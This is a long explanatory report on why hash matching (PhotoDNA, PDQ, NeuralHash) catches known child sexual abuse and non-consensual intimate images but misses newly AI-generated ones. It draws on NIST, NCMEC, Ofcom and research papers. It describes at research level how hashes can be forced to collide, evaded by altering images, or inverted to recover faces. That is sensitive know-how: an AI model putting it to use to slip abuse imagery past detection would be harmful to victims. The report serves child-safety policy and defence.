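# Limits of hash matching for identifying known harmful synthetic images

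## How hash matching works and what NIST said about it

Hash matching recognises images that somebody has already confirmed to be abusive. A platform computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each picture its users upload and checks whether it is on a shared list. Because the method only finds copies of known images, it misses new images made with generative AI, whose hashes are not yet on any list.

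Platforms use hash matching against child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or videos of the sexual abuse or exploitation of children, and against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning intimate images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. It works as well as it does because so much of this material is old. Microsoft, describing how its matching tool came about, recalls that many of the same pictures of abused children kept circulating online. Once a reviewer has confirmed such a picture and added its hash to a list, every platform that uses the list can recognise the next copy automatically.

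*Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, distinguishes matching tools from predictive models. A matching tool compares an upload with an existing library, while a predictive model, such as a classifier, tries to identify what a new picture contains. Hash matching does not try to identify content, even when it uses the more tolerant "perceptual" hashes, whose name might suggest otherwise.

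### Exact and approximate fingerprints

A cryptographic hash function, such as MD5 or SHA-1, works on the bytes of a file. It is designed so that the smallest change in those bytes produces an entirely different output, which is called the avalanche effect. Shenkman and colleagues point out that changing the shade of one pixel in a high-resolution photograph is enough. Two files with the same cryptographic hash are, for practical purposes, the same file, so matching them requires no similarity threshold.

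The method misses every copy that differs at all from the original, and pictures change constantly as people pass them on, often without any wish to hide something, for example when a service shrinks them or saves them in another format. The result may look exactly the same to a viewer, yet its hash no longer matches the original's. ICMEC's *PhotoDNA*, a short description from the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children, gives this shortcoming as the reason for a different kind of fingerprint. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, notes that an investigator has to look at each copy the software fails to recognise. It conservatively estimates these repeat exposures at hundreds of thousands a year in Australian law enforcement alone.

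A perceptual hash function works on the picture as a viewer would see it, and gives similar pictures similar hashes. This allows it to match the resized and resaved copies, but someone has to define "similar" and choose a cut-off.

### From picture to hash

Perceptual hash functions follow similar steps. They shrink and simplify the image, measure the coarse structure that remains, and turn the measurements into a hash. The platform then compares the hash with those on the list and applies a threshold to decide whether they match. PhotoDNA and PDQ measure that structure differently.

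PhotoDNA is the older of the two. Microsoft Research created it, and Hany Farid, a digital imaging specialist at Dartmouth College, developed it further. In December 2009, Microsoft announced that it was donating the technology to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of such material and keeps a hash list of it (Microsoft, 2009). In an interview for SafeToNet Foundation's *Digital Crime Scenes* (2021), Farid called PhotoDNA a collaboration with Microsoft, correcting the common claim that he invented it.

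PhotoDNA converts a picture to greyscale, lays a grid over it and gives each small square a numerical value. These values make up the hash. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology*, a report from the British communications regulator, places PhotoDNA in a family of functions that divide images into squares. Some of these functions record whether a square is brighter than the average of all the squares, some compare it with its neighbours, and some estimate how strong the edges inside it are. Microsoft charges nothing for PhotoDNA, but users must sign a licence, and Dalins and colleagues describe its use as largely limited to organisations that deal directly with child abuse material.

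PDQ has no such restriction. Facebook, now Meta, released it as open-source software in August 2019. The name stands for a *p*erceptual algorithm that uses a *d*iscrete cosine transform and reports the *q*uality of the image. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) credits an earlier algorithm, pHash, as a major influence, although Facebook's engineers built PDQ from scratch.

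The documentation of an independent implementation, pkg.go.dev's *PDQ* (2026), describes how the software computes a hash. The software first shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels and converts it to greyscale. It then blurs the picture and shrinks it again to a 64-by-64 grid of brightness values. The discrete cosine transform rewrites that grid as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. PDQ keeps only the strengths of the broad patterns, a block of 16 by 16. It finds the median of those 256 strengths and writes a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for each of the others, which produces a 256-bit hash.

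Resizing a picture or saving it in another format mostly changes fine detail, which PDQ discards, so the copy keeps nearly the same hash. PDQ also gives each hash a quality score from 0 to 100, because an almost featureless image has too little structure to produce a reliable hash. The recommendation is to discard any hash that scores below 50.

### Distance and threshold

Suppose a simplified hash function divides a picture into eight squares, measures the brightness of each on a scale from 0 to 255, and writes a 1 for every square above the median and a 0 for the rest. A confirmed image has the brightness values 200, 60, 180, 170, 50, 190, 40 and 70. The median is 120, so the hash that goes on the list is 10110100. Somebody then reposts the picture with a caption that darkens the third square to 90 and lightens the fifth to 130. The median of the copy is 110, and its hash is 10011100.

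The Hamming distance between two hashes of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. The table also includes a picture unrelated to the other two.

| Picture | Hash | Hamming distance from the listed hash |
|---|---|---|
| Listed image | 10110100 | 0 |
| Copy with caption | 10011100 | 2 (third and fifth positions) |
| Unrelated picture | 01100110 | 4 (first, second, fourth and seventh) |

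The match threshold is the largest distance at which the platform treats two hashes as the same image. With a threshold of 2, the toy system flags the copy but not the unrelated picture. With a threshold of 4, it flags both.

Even the stricter threshold would be useless in practice, because an eight-bit hash has too few possible values. The median rule gives every toy hash four ones and four zeros (as long as no two squares tie at the median), and only 70 such strings exist. Of these, 17 are within a distance of 2 from the listed hash and 53 are within a distance of 4. If unrelated pictures were spread evenly over the 70 strings, about a quarter would match at the stricter threshold and about three quarters at the looser one. With any perceptual hash, raising the threshold catches more heavily altered copies, but it also matches any unrelated pictures whose hashes fall within the larger distance.

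A 256-bit hash leaves far more room to tell images apart. Two unrelated images should differ in about half the positions, for an average distance of 128. Meta's documentation, as quoted on pkg.go.dev, recommends treating two hashes as a match at a distance of 31 or less. Dalins and colleagues give the figure as 30. The difference rarely matters, because a distance of exactly 31 hardly ever occurs. PDQ's median rule gives an image of reasonable quality as many ones as zeros, and two strings with the same number of ones always differ in an even number of places.

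Dalins and colleagues averaged each bit of the hash over their collections of images and found some bias, most clearly in the abuse material. They suggest that pictures of one genre tend to share features, as passport photographs share a head and shoulders against a flat background. An innocent picture with roughly the same layout of light and dark as a listed one is therefore more likely to match falsely at a threshold of 31 than it would be if the 256 bits behaved like independent tosses of a fair coin. In that case, the standard deviation of the distance would be 8, 31 would lie about twelve standard deviations below the average, and accidental matches would practically never happen. Pictures with a similar layout are also among the first additional false matches when a platform loosens the threshold.

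The same team tested which altered copies the threshold catches. They made altered copies of 225,887 images from ten Australian investigations, all reviewed by police and classed as child exploitation material, and measured how far each copy's hash had moved. Of the copies in a new file format, 99.96% stayed within a distance of 30, and nearly 95% had exactly the same hash as the original. Almost all copies reduced to 256 pixels on the longer side also matched, and adding a line of text usually changed fewer than 20 bits of the hash. Some heavier edits pushed copies past the threshold. The team found that catching those would require several hashes for each image and a threshold near 60, which they warned would slow down searches and produce more false positives.

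These results are for copies of listed images and don't suggest that PDQ would match a new picture of the same kind of abuse. PDQ's 256-bit hash records an image's coarse pattern of light and dark, not its subject, so a new image falls within the threshold only if its pattern happens to resemble that of a listed image.

### What NIST proposes for AI-generated images

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government body for measurement and technical standards. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4, 2024) surveys technical measures against the harms of AI-generated media. One chapter covers AI-generated CSAM and NCII (AIG-CSAM and AIG-NCII). Most of the chapter is about ways to stop models from producing such images or to trace the images to their origin. Section 5.4, "Hashing Confirmed AIG-CSAM and AIG-NCII", covers what can happen after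 somebody has identified an image.

Under NIST's proposal, whoever identifies a synthetic image as CSAM or NCII could hash it with a cryptographic or perceptual function and store the hash in a shared database. Other platforms could then "detect and act on the content if it reappears". NIST expects this to slow the image's spread and spare the people it depicts further exposure. Service providers already use cryptographic hashes in this way, and NCMEC has begun adding reported AI-generated CSAM to its database.

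One sentence in the published text states that hashing "will prevent all harms" of such material, "but it could reduce the impact and severity of these harms", which makes sense only if a "not" is missing. At the same point in the public draft of April 2024, NIST had written that the solution "may not prevent the harms". The final wording is therefore not a reliable statement of NIST's view.

Most of NIST's section is about caveats, and the most serious ones concern the hash lists more than the mathematics. NIST notes that a hash database can be only as accurate as the choice of images people submit and how they classify them. Reporting practice and law are well established for photographs of real abuse but less clear for synthetic images. A fully generated picture may show a young person whose age can't be determined, or conduct that may or may not count as explicit, and reviewers have no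 settled rule for such cases. An international working group has drawn up a Universal Classification Schema so that organisations under different laws can label material in the same terms, but someone still has to decide which label applies.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is harder to identify because it is defined by a lack of consent, which a reviewer cannot see in a picture. Consent can also be partial. NIST gives the example of a person who allows someone to use a photograph to generate a new image but does not agree to the distribution of that image. In practice, the system relies mainly on victims to identify the images through services such as StopNCII.org. Accurate labelling still requires human reviewers, and the work damages their mental health.

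A listing also identifies an image only as CSAM or NCII, without giving its context or severity. A platform that receives a match learns that someone listed the image, but not whether that decision was doubtful. NIST also notes some technical weaknesses, including that different files can have the same hash, that people can alter images to defeat perceptual matching, and that AI models can reconstruct pictures from some perceptual hashes.

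The chapter ends with a list of subjects that need more research and development, three of which directly concern hashing. First, NIST wants civil society, industry and law enforcement to coordinate in producing and sharing hashes of AI-generated CSAM and NCII, and to establish methods for testing whether mitigations work. Second, it wants shared databases of those hashes and of web addresses or other identifiers for models built to generate such content, so that platforms can remove the models as well as the images. Third, it wants researchers to examine whether perceptual hashing can be made to preserve privacy. NIST added the shared databases in the final version; the draft had asked only for coordination and work on privacy. Another item, on relieving victims of the burden of proof when they seek the removal of AI-generated NCII, is also relevant to hashing because the lists of such images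 depend heavily on what victims submit.

NIST does not ask, in either the section or the research list, whether hashing works on new images. The wording implies the limit, since the heading uses the word "confirmed", the databases are to hold hashes of "known" material, and content is detected if it "reappears". A reader who turns straight to the appendix of technical tools could miss this. PhotoDNA and PDQ appear only there, with the description "Detects CSAM content". The entry for Thorn, an organisation that builds child-safety software, specifies "known and unknown CSAM".

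## Why a newly generated image has no match on the shared lists

A hash list can contain an image only after somebody has found it, recognised it as abusive and submitted it. Somebody did this long ago for a photograph that has circulated for years, but nobody has done it yet for an image that a model produced this morning.

### How an image gets onto NCMEC's list

A moderator at a social media company may find a picture of child abuse that isn't on any list. American law requires the company to report it to the CyberTipline, NCMEC's reporting service for suspected child sexual exploitation. NCMEC's analysts label the file with the type of content and the child's estimated age range. After that, NCMEC's own systems recognise the picture whenever another company reports it, so the analysts don't have to view every copy.

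According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts review an image or video at least three times to confirm that it is CSAM before they add its hash to the list that companies receive. The repeated reviews are justified because a mistaken entry could cause false matches at every company that uses the list. But they take time, and until they are finished, a newly generated image can spread to other platforms without matching anything on the list.

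At the end of 2025 the shared list held more than 12.1 million hashes. By then NCMEC had labelled more than 77.1 million files, so a label doesn't mean that platforms can match the file. Using the list is voluntary, and 78 companies had chosen to do so. More than 2,000 are registered to send reports to the CyberTipline, and just over 300 sent any in 2025. Some companies that don't use NCMEC's list may rely on different ones, but a service that never checks NCMEC's list can still miss a picture that is on it.

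### Lists that start with the person depicted

Lists of NCII depend mainly on the people who appear in the images. Adults can use StopNCII.org, which the British charity SWGfL runs through its Revenge Porn Helpline. Users select pictures on their own phone or computer, and the tool computes the hashes there. As SWGfL explains in *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, the device sends only the hash to StopNCII.org and the participating companies. Victims therefore don't have to show the picture to strangers, but StopNCII.org can't look at the picture behind a hash, so only the platform that finds a match can check it.

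For images taken before the person turned 18, NCMEC runs a similar service called Take It Down. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 submissions, covering more than 273,000 images and videos. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* tells victims they can use the service for AI-generated images as well as real ones.

Services such as StopNCII.org can work before an image has appeared online. Someone who fears that a former partner will post an intimate photograph can submit its hash in advance, but StopNCII.org requires them to still have the photograph, because the tool needs it to create the hash. The person who made a fake may hold the only copy, and a victim who has never seen the fake can't submit its hash. Submitting the ordinary photograph from which somebody might make a fake doesn't help either. StopNCII.org requires that the image show the person nude, semi-nude or in a sexual act, and the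 hash of a clothed portrait would mostly match copies of that portrait.

Once the fake surfaces, an adult who can obtain a copy can hash it. Someone who knows only where it is can ask the platform to remove it. A victim who doesn't know the fake exists can do neither and depends on someone else finding it.

### What regulators ask of platforms

In May 2026 Britain and the United States increased the pressure on platforms to deal with intimate images. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 18 May, recommends that certain services use hash matching to detect intimate image abuse, with a database equivalent to StopNCII.org's or better. Ofcom also names generative AI as one cause of the growth in this abuse. If more services check a good list, they will catch more reposts of listed fakes, but they can't match a new fake until it has been added to the list.

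The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name. Under the Act, a platform that receives a valid removal request has 48 hours to take the image down and to "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". The request must include enough information for the platform to locate the image, so a victim needs to know where the fake is but doesn't need a copy of it.

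It is less clear how far the duty regarding copies extends. If "identical" means identical files, a platform could comply by using cryptographic hashes and still leave up a resized version that looks the same. The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) calls the meaning of "reasonable efforts" unclear and suggests that platforms consider perceptual hashing. In its guidance to platforms, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this part of the Act, says that victims don't have to report duplicates themselves and that the law also covers AI-made forgeries. The FTC only suggests that platforms use hashing to keep removed images from reappearing and share the hashes with StopNCII.org or NCMEC.

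Enforcement began on 19 May 2026, with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. That month, FTC officials sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a sexualised one. The companies appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was inviting complaints about platforms that had missed the 48-hour limit.

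### Five kinds of image

What a list can do about an abusive image depends on whether the image, or the one it came from, is already on it.

| Image that somebody uploads | Relevant hash on the list | Can it match? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a listed photograph | The photograph's | Yes, within the match threshold |
| Copy of a listed synthetic image | The synthetic image's | Yes, within the match threshold |
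| New AI alteration of a listed image | Only the original's | Uncertain |
| New AI alteration of an ordinary photograph | None | Not until somebody finds, confirms and lists it |
| New, wholly generated image | None | Not until somebody finds, confirms and lists it |

A hash function works the same way on a photograph and a synthetic image, so once NCMEC has listed an AI-generated image, platforms can recognise copies of it as reliably as copies of any other listed image. NIST recommends this use of hash matching.

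It is harder to judge whether an altered version of a listed image will match. NCMEC reports that offenders use AI to manipulate existing abuse imagery of known victims and create new content from it. A perceptual hash of the result will match if enough of the original's broad pattern of light and dark remains. The tests by Dalins and colleagues are little help in estimating how often that happens, because they covered conventional edits and date from 2019, before today's image generators.

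A fake made from an ordinary photograph, such as a school portrait, has no listed image to match, however closely it resembles the original, because the original is lawful and on no list. Often the child has to discover the fake before anyone can list it. Children are reporting more such fakes. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and assesses CSAM, takes reports from children about sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In 2026 it had already received 420 reports of images that the children believed somebody had faked or altered to look explicit, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The figures come from InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian article.

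A wholly generated image has no original, so it could match a listed image only by accident. That would be a false match even if the new image happened to be abusive. Once the new image is listed, hash matching will catch later copies of it, but not the next image from the same model.

A platform may also gain less from listing a generated image. NCMEC describes one child whose abuse imagery has circulated for 20 years and appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times. Reviewing such images three times saves a great deal of later work and spares many people from seeing them. Reviewing a generated image takes the same effort, but the listing may never produce a match if the maker posts the image once and then generates another.

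### What the 2025 reports can and can't tell us

NCMEC's data are only a partial test of this argument, because they cover what companies and the public reported. They don't include abusive images that no list, classifier or person caught.

Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million, or 48% by NCMEC's calculation, were unique. "Unique" means only that NCMEC counts repeated copies once, so the figure doesn't show how many images were synthetic or how many were too new to be on a hash list. Suppose a company reports 100 images, of which 90 are copies of one listed picture and ten are single copies of other listed pictures. Eleven of the images are unique, but all of them were already on the list.

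The way companies find images also skews the figures. A platform that relies heavily on hash matching will mostly report known images, whatever else its users share. Known images therefore probably make up a larger share of the reports than of the abusive images in circulation, but nobody can work out how much larger from the reports alone.

Counts of AI-generated images have a similar problem. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff categorised more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that sent the reports had flagged just over 11,000, although the reporting form had included an option to do so since October 2023. NCMEC's total is small next to the tens of millions of files it receives each year. That could mean that synthetic images were still fairly rare, or that companies seldom detected them.

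Labelling has since improved at one large company. In *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, Brooks (2026) announced for Google that its classifiers had tagged roughly 50,000 files as likely AI-generated in 30 days, more than four times as many as all companies together had flagged in the previous three years. The tagged files made up about 6% of those analysed. Google applies the tags to material it is reporting to NCMEC, so the percentage doesn't account for anything Google missed.

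In its own assessments, the IWF identified 4,512 AI-generated child sexual abuse images in 2025 and 6,310 in the first half of 2026, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. That is nearly three times the previous year's average pace. The 2026 count covers only still images, and it too depends on what analysts come across. But the number of new images needing review is growing quickly, even at a single organisation.

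### The 1.5 million "AI-related" reports

In March 2026, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) put the number of 2025 reports linked to generative AI at more than 1.5 million. This is the most widely quoted figure, but it is the least useful one for judging how many synthetic images exist, because the link could take very different forms.

| What the reports concerned | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
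| Amazon's scans of AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI tools, without text prompts | More than 145,000 |
| Some link to generative AI, with too little information to say what | More than 133,000 |
| Users uploading images and adding text prompts to try to generate CSAM | More than 30,000 |
| CSAM found in training data, apart from Amazon's reports | More than 12,000 |
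| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | More than 3,000 |

The rows add up to only about 1.43 million. In a later version of its overview, NCMEC gives a total of more than 400,000, excluding Amazon's reports. It also raises the number of reports with too little information to more than 200,000, and with that change the categories roughly fit the total.

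NCMEC also counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing AI-generated CSAM, generating it or trying to. That equals the sum of the 145,000, 30,000 and 7,000 in the table. If NCMEC added those figures to get its total, about four fifths of these reports concerned people using AI tools on a file that was already CSAM.

Amazon's reports caused the greatest confusion. The New York Times wrote that there were 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, traces the confusion to a single checkbox on the reporting form, labelled "Generative AI". The letter explains that companies tick it for new synthetic images, but also for text prompts and for old abuse photographs that they find in training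 data.

Amazon's reports contained no newly generated images. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI* (2026), the company told reporters in January 2026 that an automated tool had compared its training data with a database of known abuse material involving real victims. Amazon had chosen an over-inclusive threshold to avoid missing anything.

Most of the files turned out not to be CSAM. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley that April, Amazon (2026) said that after human review it had confirmed 4,376 of 1,098,047 reports. It had retracted the other 1,093,671 as false positives, about 250 for every real match. Amazon had scanned billions of items, so the tool wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand. But known CSAM was much rarer still, so false matches far outnumbered real ones.

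Whether such a loose threshold makes sense depends on what the company does with a match. A developer loses very little by dropping a million harmless pictures from a collection of billions, and in this case the filtering also kept 4,376 abusive files out of the training data. Sending a million unreviewed matches to NCMEC is harder to justify. According to the reply Pfefferkorn received from NCMEC, Amazon's reports included neither the files nor their hashes, so NCMEC could not check them.

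Matching could also help in cases like the 145,000 reports about users who engaged with or altered a CSAM file. NCMEC's breakdown doesn't show how companies detected these files. The reports included no text prompts, so the companies probably recognised the files themselves, using a hash list, a classifier or both. If a file is a known image, an AI service can match it at upload and refuse to process it. Checking before the image is altered matters because the altered version might not match anything on the list.

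## False matches, the NeuralHash collisions and what hashes can reveal

A newly generated image goes unmatched because nobody has listed it, and a better hash function wouldn't change that. Hash functions can also miss a copy of a listed image or wrongly match an innocent picture to an abusive one.

### How accidental matches add up

If the hashes of two unrelated images match with probability p and the list holds N hashes, the chance that an innocent upload matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This is approximately Np when Np is small.

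If the chance p that an innocent upload matches any one hash is 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion, then with the N = 12.1 million hashes on NCMEC's list, Np is 1.21 × 10⁻⁷. About one innocent upload in eight million would get a false match, or about 121 in a billion. With the same hash function and threshold, a list twice as long would produce about 242. Each hash added for a generated image raises the expected number of false matches, even if nobody reposts that image.

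The value of 10⁻¹⁴ is an assumption and is hard to check, since a tester would need about 100 trillion comparisons to see a single error. Real pictures tend to share features, so p is higher than the roughly 10⁻³⁷ we would get for PDQ's recommended threshold by treating the bits as independent coin tosses.

### Measured distances

McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random. The table shows their results for four hash functions, converted into bits. Blockhash uses the average colour of blocks of the image, and Apple developed NeuralHash.

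| Hash function | Length | Standard deviation of the distance | The same for independent bits | Closest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 256 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 10 |
| pHash | 64 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 6 |
| NeuralHash | 96 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 5 |
| Blockhash | 256 | 20.1 | 8.0 | 2 |

A wider spread of distances puts more unrelated pairs close together. Blockhash does badly on this measure, NeuralHash's spread is somewhat wider than coin tosses would give, and PDQ's is very close to the ideal. Yet PDQ's closest pair differed in only 10 bits, well inside the recommended threshold. That pair may have been two versions of one photograph, because McKeown and Buchanan had removed only exact duplicates. False matches come from the rare pairs with the smallest distances, and the standard deviation describes typical pairs.

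*MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset, gives some harmless examples of such pairs. A search for duplicates using pHash found groups of unrelated pictures whose hashes differed by only one bit. One group showed small objects on a plain background, including a bee, a motocross rider and a coffee mug. Adding the same border to unrelated photographs can also bring their hashes closer together. When McKeown and Buchanan did this with a black border, the average Blockhash distance fell from 49% of the bits to 33%, although PDQ's fell only from 50% to 48%.

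False matches are more likely between pictures of faces, which matters for abuse images. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) tested NeuralHash and PhotoDNA on 202,599 celebrity portraits. With NeuralHash, the first two different portraits with exactly the same hash appeared after about 70,000 hashes. If the hash's bits were independent, this would be expected to take about 12 trillion hashes, even allowing for the bias of each bit. An equally large set of pictures without people produced no false matches with either function.

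Microsoft doesn't disclose PhotoDNA's matching threshold, so the researchers tried two suggested by earlier work. Among roughly 20 billion pairs of portraits, the stricter threshold produced one false match and the looser one produced 32. One false match in 20 billion pairs means a false-match probability p of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which a hash of 34 independent bits would achieve, although PhotoDNA's hash has 1,152 bits.

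With that p, a list of 12.1 million hashes would produce about 600,000 false matches per billion innocent uploads. This estimate would hold only if every upload and every listed image resembled a celebrity portrait, and it rests on a single pair. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that their portraits are mostly frontal and less varied than real abuse material, which they had no access to. The true figure is probably much lower, but their results show that it can't be calculated from the length of the hash.

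Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also question the best-known accuracy claim for PhotoDNA, a false positive rate of at most one in 50 billion. They trace the claim, which the European Commission repeated in 2023, to a 2019 report by Farid that doesn't explain how he arrived at the figure. In 2008, Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid had set the same figure as a design requirement, limiting how often the technology could misclassify an image. To meet that requirement with today's list, p would have to be below 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

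With the stricter threshold, PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of the pairs that the researchers considered the same picture, compared with 17.8% with the looser one. But some of those pairs were separate shots in nearly the same pose, so the percentages overstate how often PhotoDNA misses a true copy.

### Precision and human review

A moderator needs to know what share of matches are correct, which is called precision. Precision depends as much on how common abusive images are among the uploads as on the hash function.

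Even with the same hash function, list and threshold, precision depends on how many uploads are copies of listed images. If a platform catches every such copy and also makes the 121 false matches described earlier, its precision is 99% when a billion uploads include 12,100 copies, but 50% when they include only 121. Amazon's scan of its training data had a precision of 0.4%.

A "false positive rate" can mean very different things. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite a rate of 0.12% that Meta reported for 2024, after appeals, without saying what it is a percentage of. It would imply a precision of 99.88% if it is a share of matches, but 1.2 million false matches per billion innocent uploads if it is a share of those uploads.

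Platforms can catch many of these errors by having people check matches before acting on them. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends this as a remedy for collisions, but reviewing every match is slow and hard on moderators. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (May 2026) sets no fixed share of matches to review. Ofcom expects more review where a platform has tuned its matching to miss as little as possible, or where it uses unverified hashes, unless other technology checks the content. Less review may be appropriate where the platform has good evidence that its matches are accurate and review would delay removal.

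Ofcom also wants platforms to weigh what an uploader would lose through a wrong decision, such as access to the service or advertising income, and how quickly they could reverse it. It recommends reviewing some content that the system did not flag, including images that users reported, because checking only the matches can't reveal missed copies. According to SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse*, platforms were to have measures against illegal intimate images in place by 30 September 2026.

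Human review easily catches some false matches, such as a coffee mug flagged as an abuse image. But pictures with similar layouts are the most likely to collide, so a listed intimate image may well match another intimate image that an adult posted willingly. The reviewer may not notice this error, because StopNCII.org holds no original to compare the picture with.

### Apple's NeuralHash plan

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check iCloud photos for known CSAM. The phone would compute each picture's NeuralHash before upload and compare it with an encrypted hash list. Security researchers had warned that someone might deliberately create an innocent picture with the same hash as an abusive one.

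Apple (2021) set out its safeguards in a review of the security risks. The list would contain only hashes that at least two child safety organisations, under different governments, had supplied independently. Apple's servers would be unable to read any match until an account exceeded a threshold, initially about 30 matches. A second, independent hash would then check the matching pictures on the server. Employees would look at low-resolution copies of those that still matched, and Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC only if the employees confirmed CSAM.

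Apple wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to be less than one in a trillion. Its test had compared 100 million photographs that weren't CSAM with hashes from NCMEC's collection and found three false matches. To be cautious, Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, an account with a million photographs would have only one false match on average, and reaching the 30 needed to flag it would be extraordinarily unlikely.

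This calculation works only if the errors are independent. People often take several nearly identical shots, and if one matches a listed image by accident, the others probably will too. Apple's test also does not show how the function performs on the pictures most likely to cause problems. A separate set of about 500,000 pornographic images of adults produced no false matches, but a set of that size would probably have produced none even if the false match rate were ten times that of the larger test.

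The first collision appeared within weeks of the announcement. A programmer reconstructed NeuralHash from Apple's software and published it, and another user then produced two different images with the same hash (MacRumors, *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*, 2021). Apple replied that the reconstructed version was not the final one, and pointed to the second hash and the human reviewers as further checks.

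A NeuralHash collision can get someone into trouble only if a forged image matches an entry on the list. Researchers later showed that people can alter innocent images to give them a chosen NeuralHash. Under Apple's plan, an attacker would also have had to get about 30 such images into the victim's iCloud library and past the second hash, and a reviewer would still have seen that they were harmless. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, human review is fairly good protection against false reports to the police, but it would probably not cope with very large numbers of forgeries. A platform that acts on a single match without review lacks these protections.

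A forced collision can give an innocent image the same hash as a listed one. It does not help anyone find abuse images that are on no list, and it does not show that people can hide those images, which go unmatched anyway.

Apple paused the plan and, according to the child safety group Heat Initiative, dropped it in December 2022. When the group challenged the decision, Apple (2023) replied that it could not build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". Apple argued that scanning private libraries would give data thieves new openings, and that governments might demand searches for other content, such as political activity. It did not mention the collisions. It warned that other platforms had flagged innocent parents over ordinary pictures of their babies, but those probably weren't hash matching errors, since a parent's new photograph would not be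 on a list of known images.

Critics hold Apple responsible for the abuse images it leaves undetected. In a letter to the company, the Kansas Attorney General said its inaction had made iCloud a leading channel for distributing CSAM. NeuralHash remains on Apple's devices, but Apple has not disclosed its purpose there. Apple has since reproduced all of Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's results and told them it was looking into solutions.

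### What a submitted hash can reveal

Take It Down has assured users that nobody can recreate a picture from its hash. However, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, recovered approximate faces from several types of hash, including the one Take It Down uses. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, found that the faces they recovered were not recognisable and that the method failed on more varied pictures. A victim whose image is already online therefore risks little by submitting its hash, but Hawkes and colleagues advise against submitting one as a precaution unless there is serious reason to expect the image to appear.

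Longer hashes could reduce false matches, but they would also carry more information about the picture. Switching to a different hash function is also difficult, because nobody can compute a new hash from an old one. NCMEC could hash its files again, but StopNCII.org doesn't have the images, so it would have to ask victims to submit them again.

### Strengthening the hashes already in use

People can deliberately alter a listed image so that its hash no longer matches. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DualShield, a defence that works with existing hash functions. Before somebody publishes an image, DualShield changes it slightly to make later copies easier to match. When a possible copy turns up, the system adds random noise to both pictures, compares them many times and takes the majority result, so that one small alteration is less likely to change the decision.

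The researchers tested DualShield on eight hash functions based on neural networks, including NeuralHash. Against attackers who knew everything about the system, it cut the average success rate of evasion from 98.6% to 11.8%. Against attackers without inside knowledge, the rate fell from 20.6% to 1.3%. For very small changes to a copy, the researchers can also guarantee, with high statistical confidence, that the copy still matches.

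However, for one function, the share of ordinary edited copies that escaped matching rose from 0.5% to 23.6%. The team did not test the standard versions of PDQ or PhotoDNA, and DualShield isn't designed to stop forced collisions. False matches stayed rare for most functions, but one matched every unrelated pair in the test, with and without the defence.

DualShield also suits a photographer protecting a picture better than a child protection agency, because it has to alter the image before publication and abusers won't do that. The noisy comparisons alone still reduced the success rate of fully informed attackers to 43.8%, but they require the reference image, and the companies that receive NCMEC's list have only its hash. A newly generated image isn't on the list, so there is no hash to compare it with.

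## Methods proposed for images that are on no list

Several methods for dealing with new abusive images don't need a hash list. They classify a picture by its content, trace its origin, or try to stop a model from producing it. The same proposals often include encrypted hash matching, although it still depends on a list.

| Method | What it examines | What it returns | Images it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
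| Classifier | The content of the picture | A score for how likely it is to be abusive | Any image, listed or not |
| Watermark or provenance record | A hidden signal or signed data | The picture's origin | Synthetic images from generators that take part |
| Prevention at the source | Training data, prompts, outputs and model files | A refusal or a removal | New images from services that cooperate |
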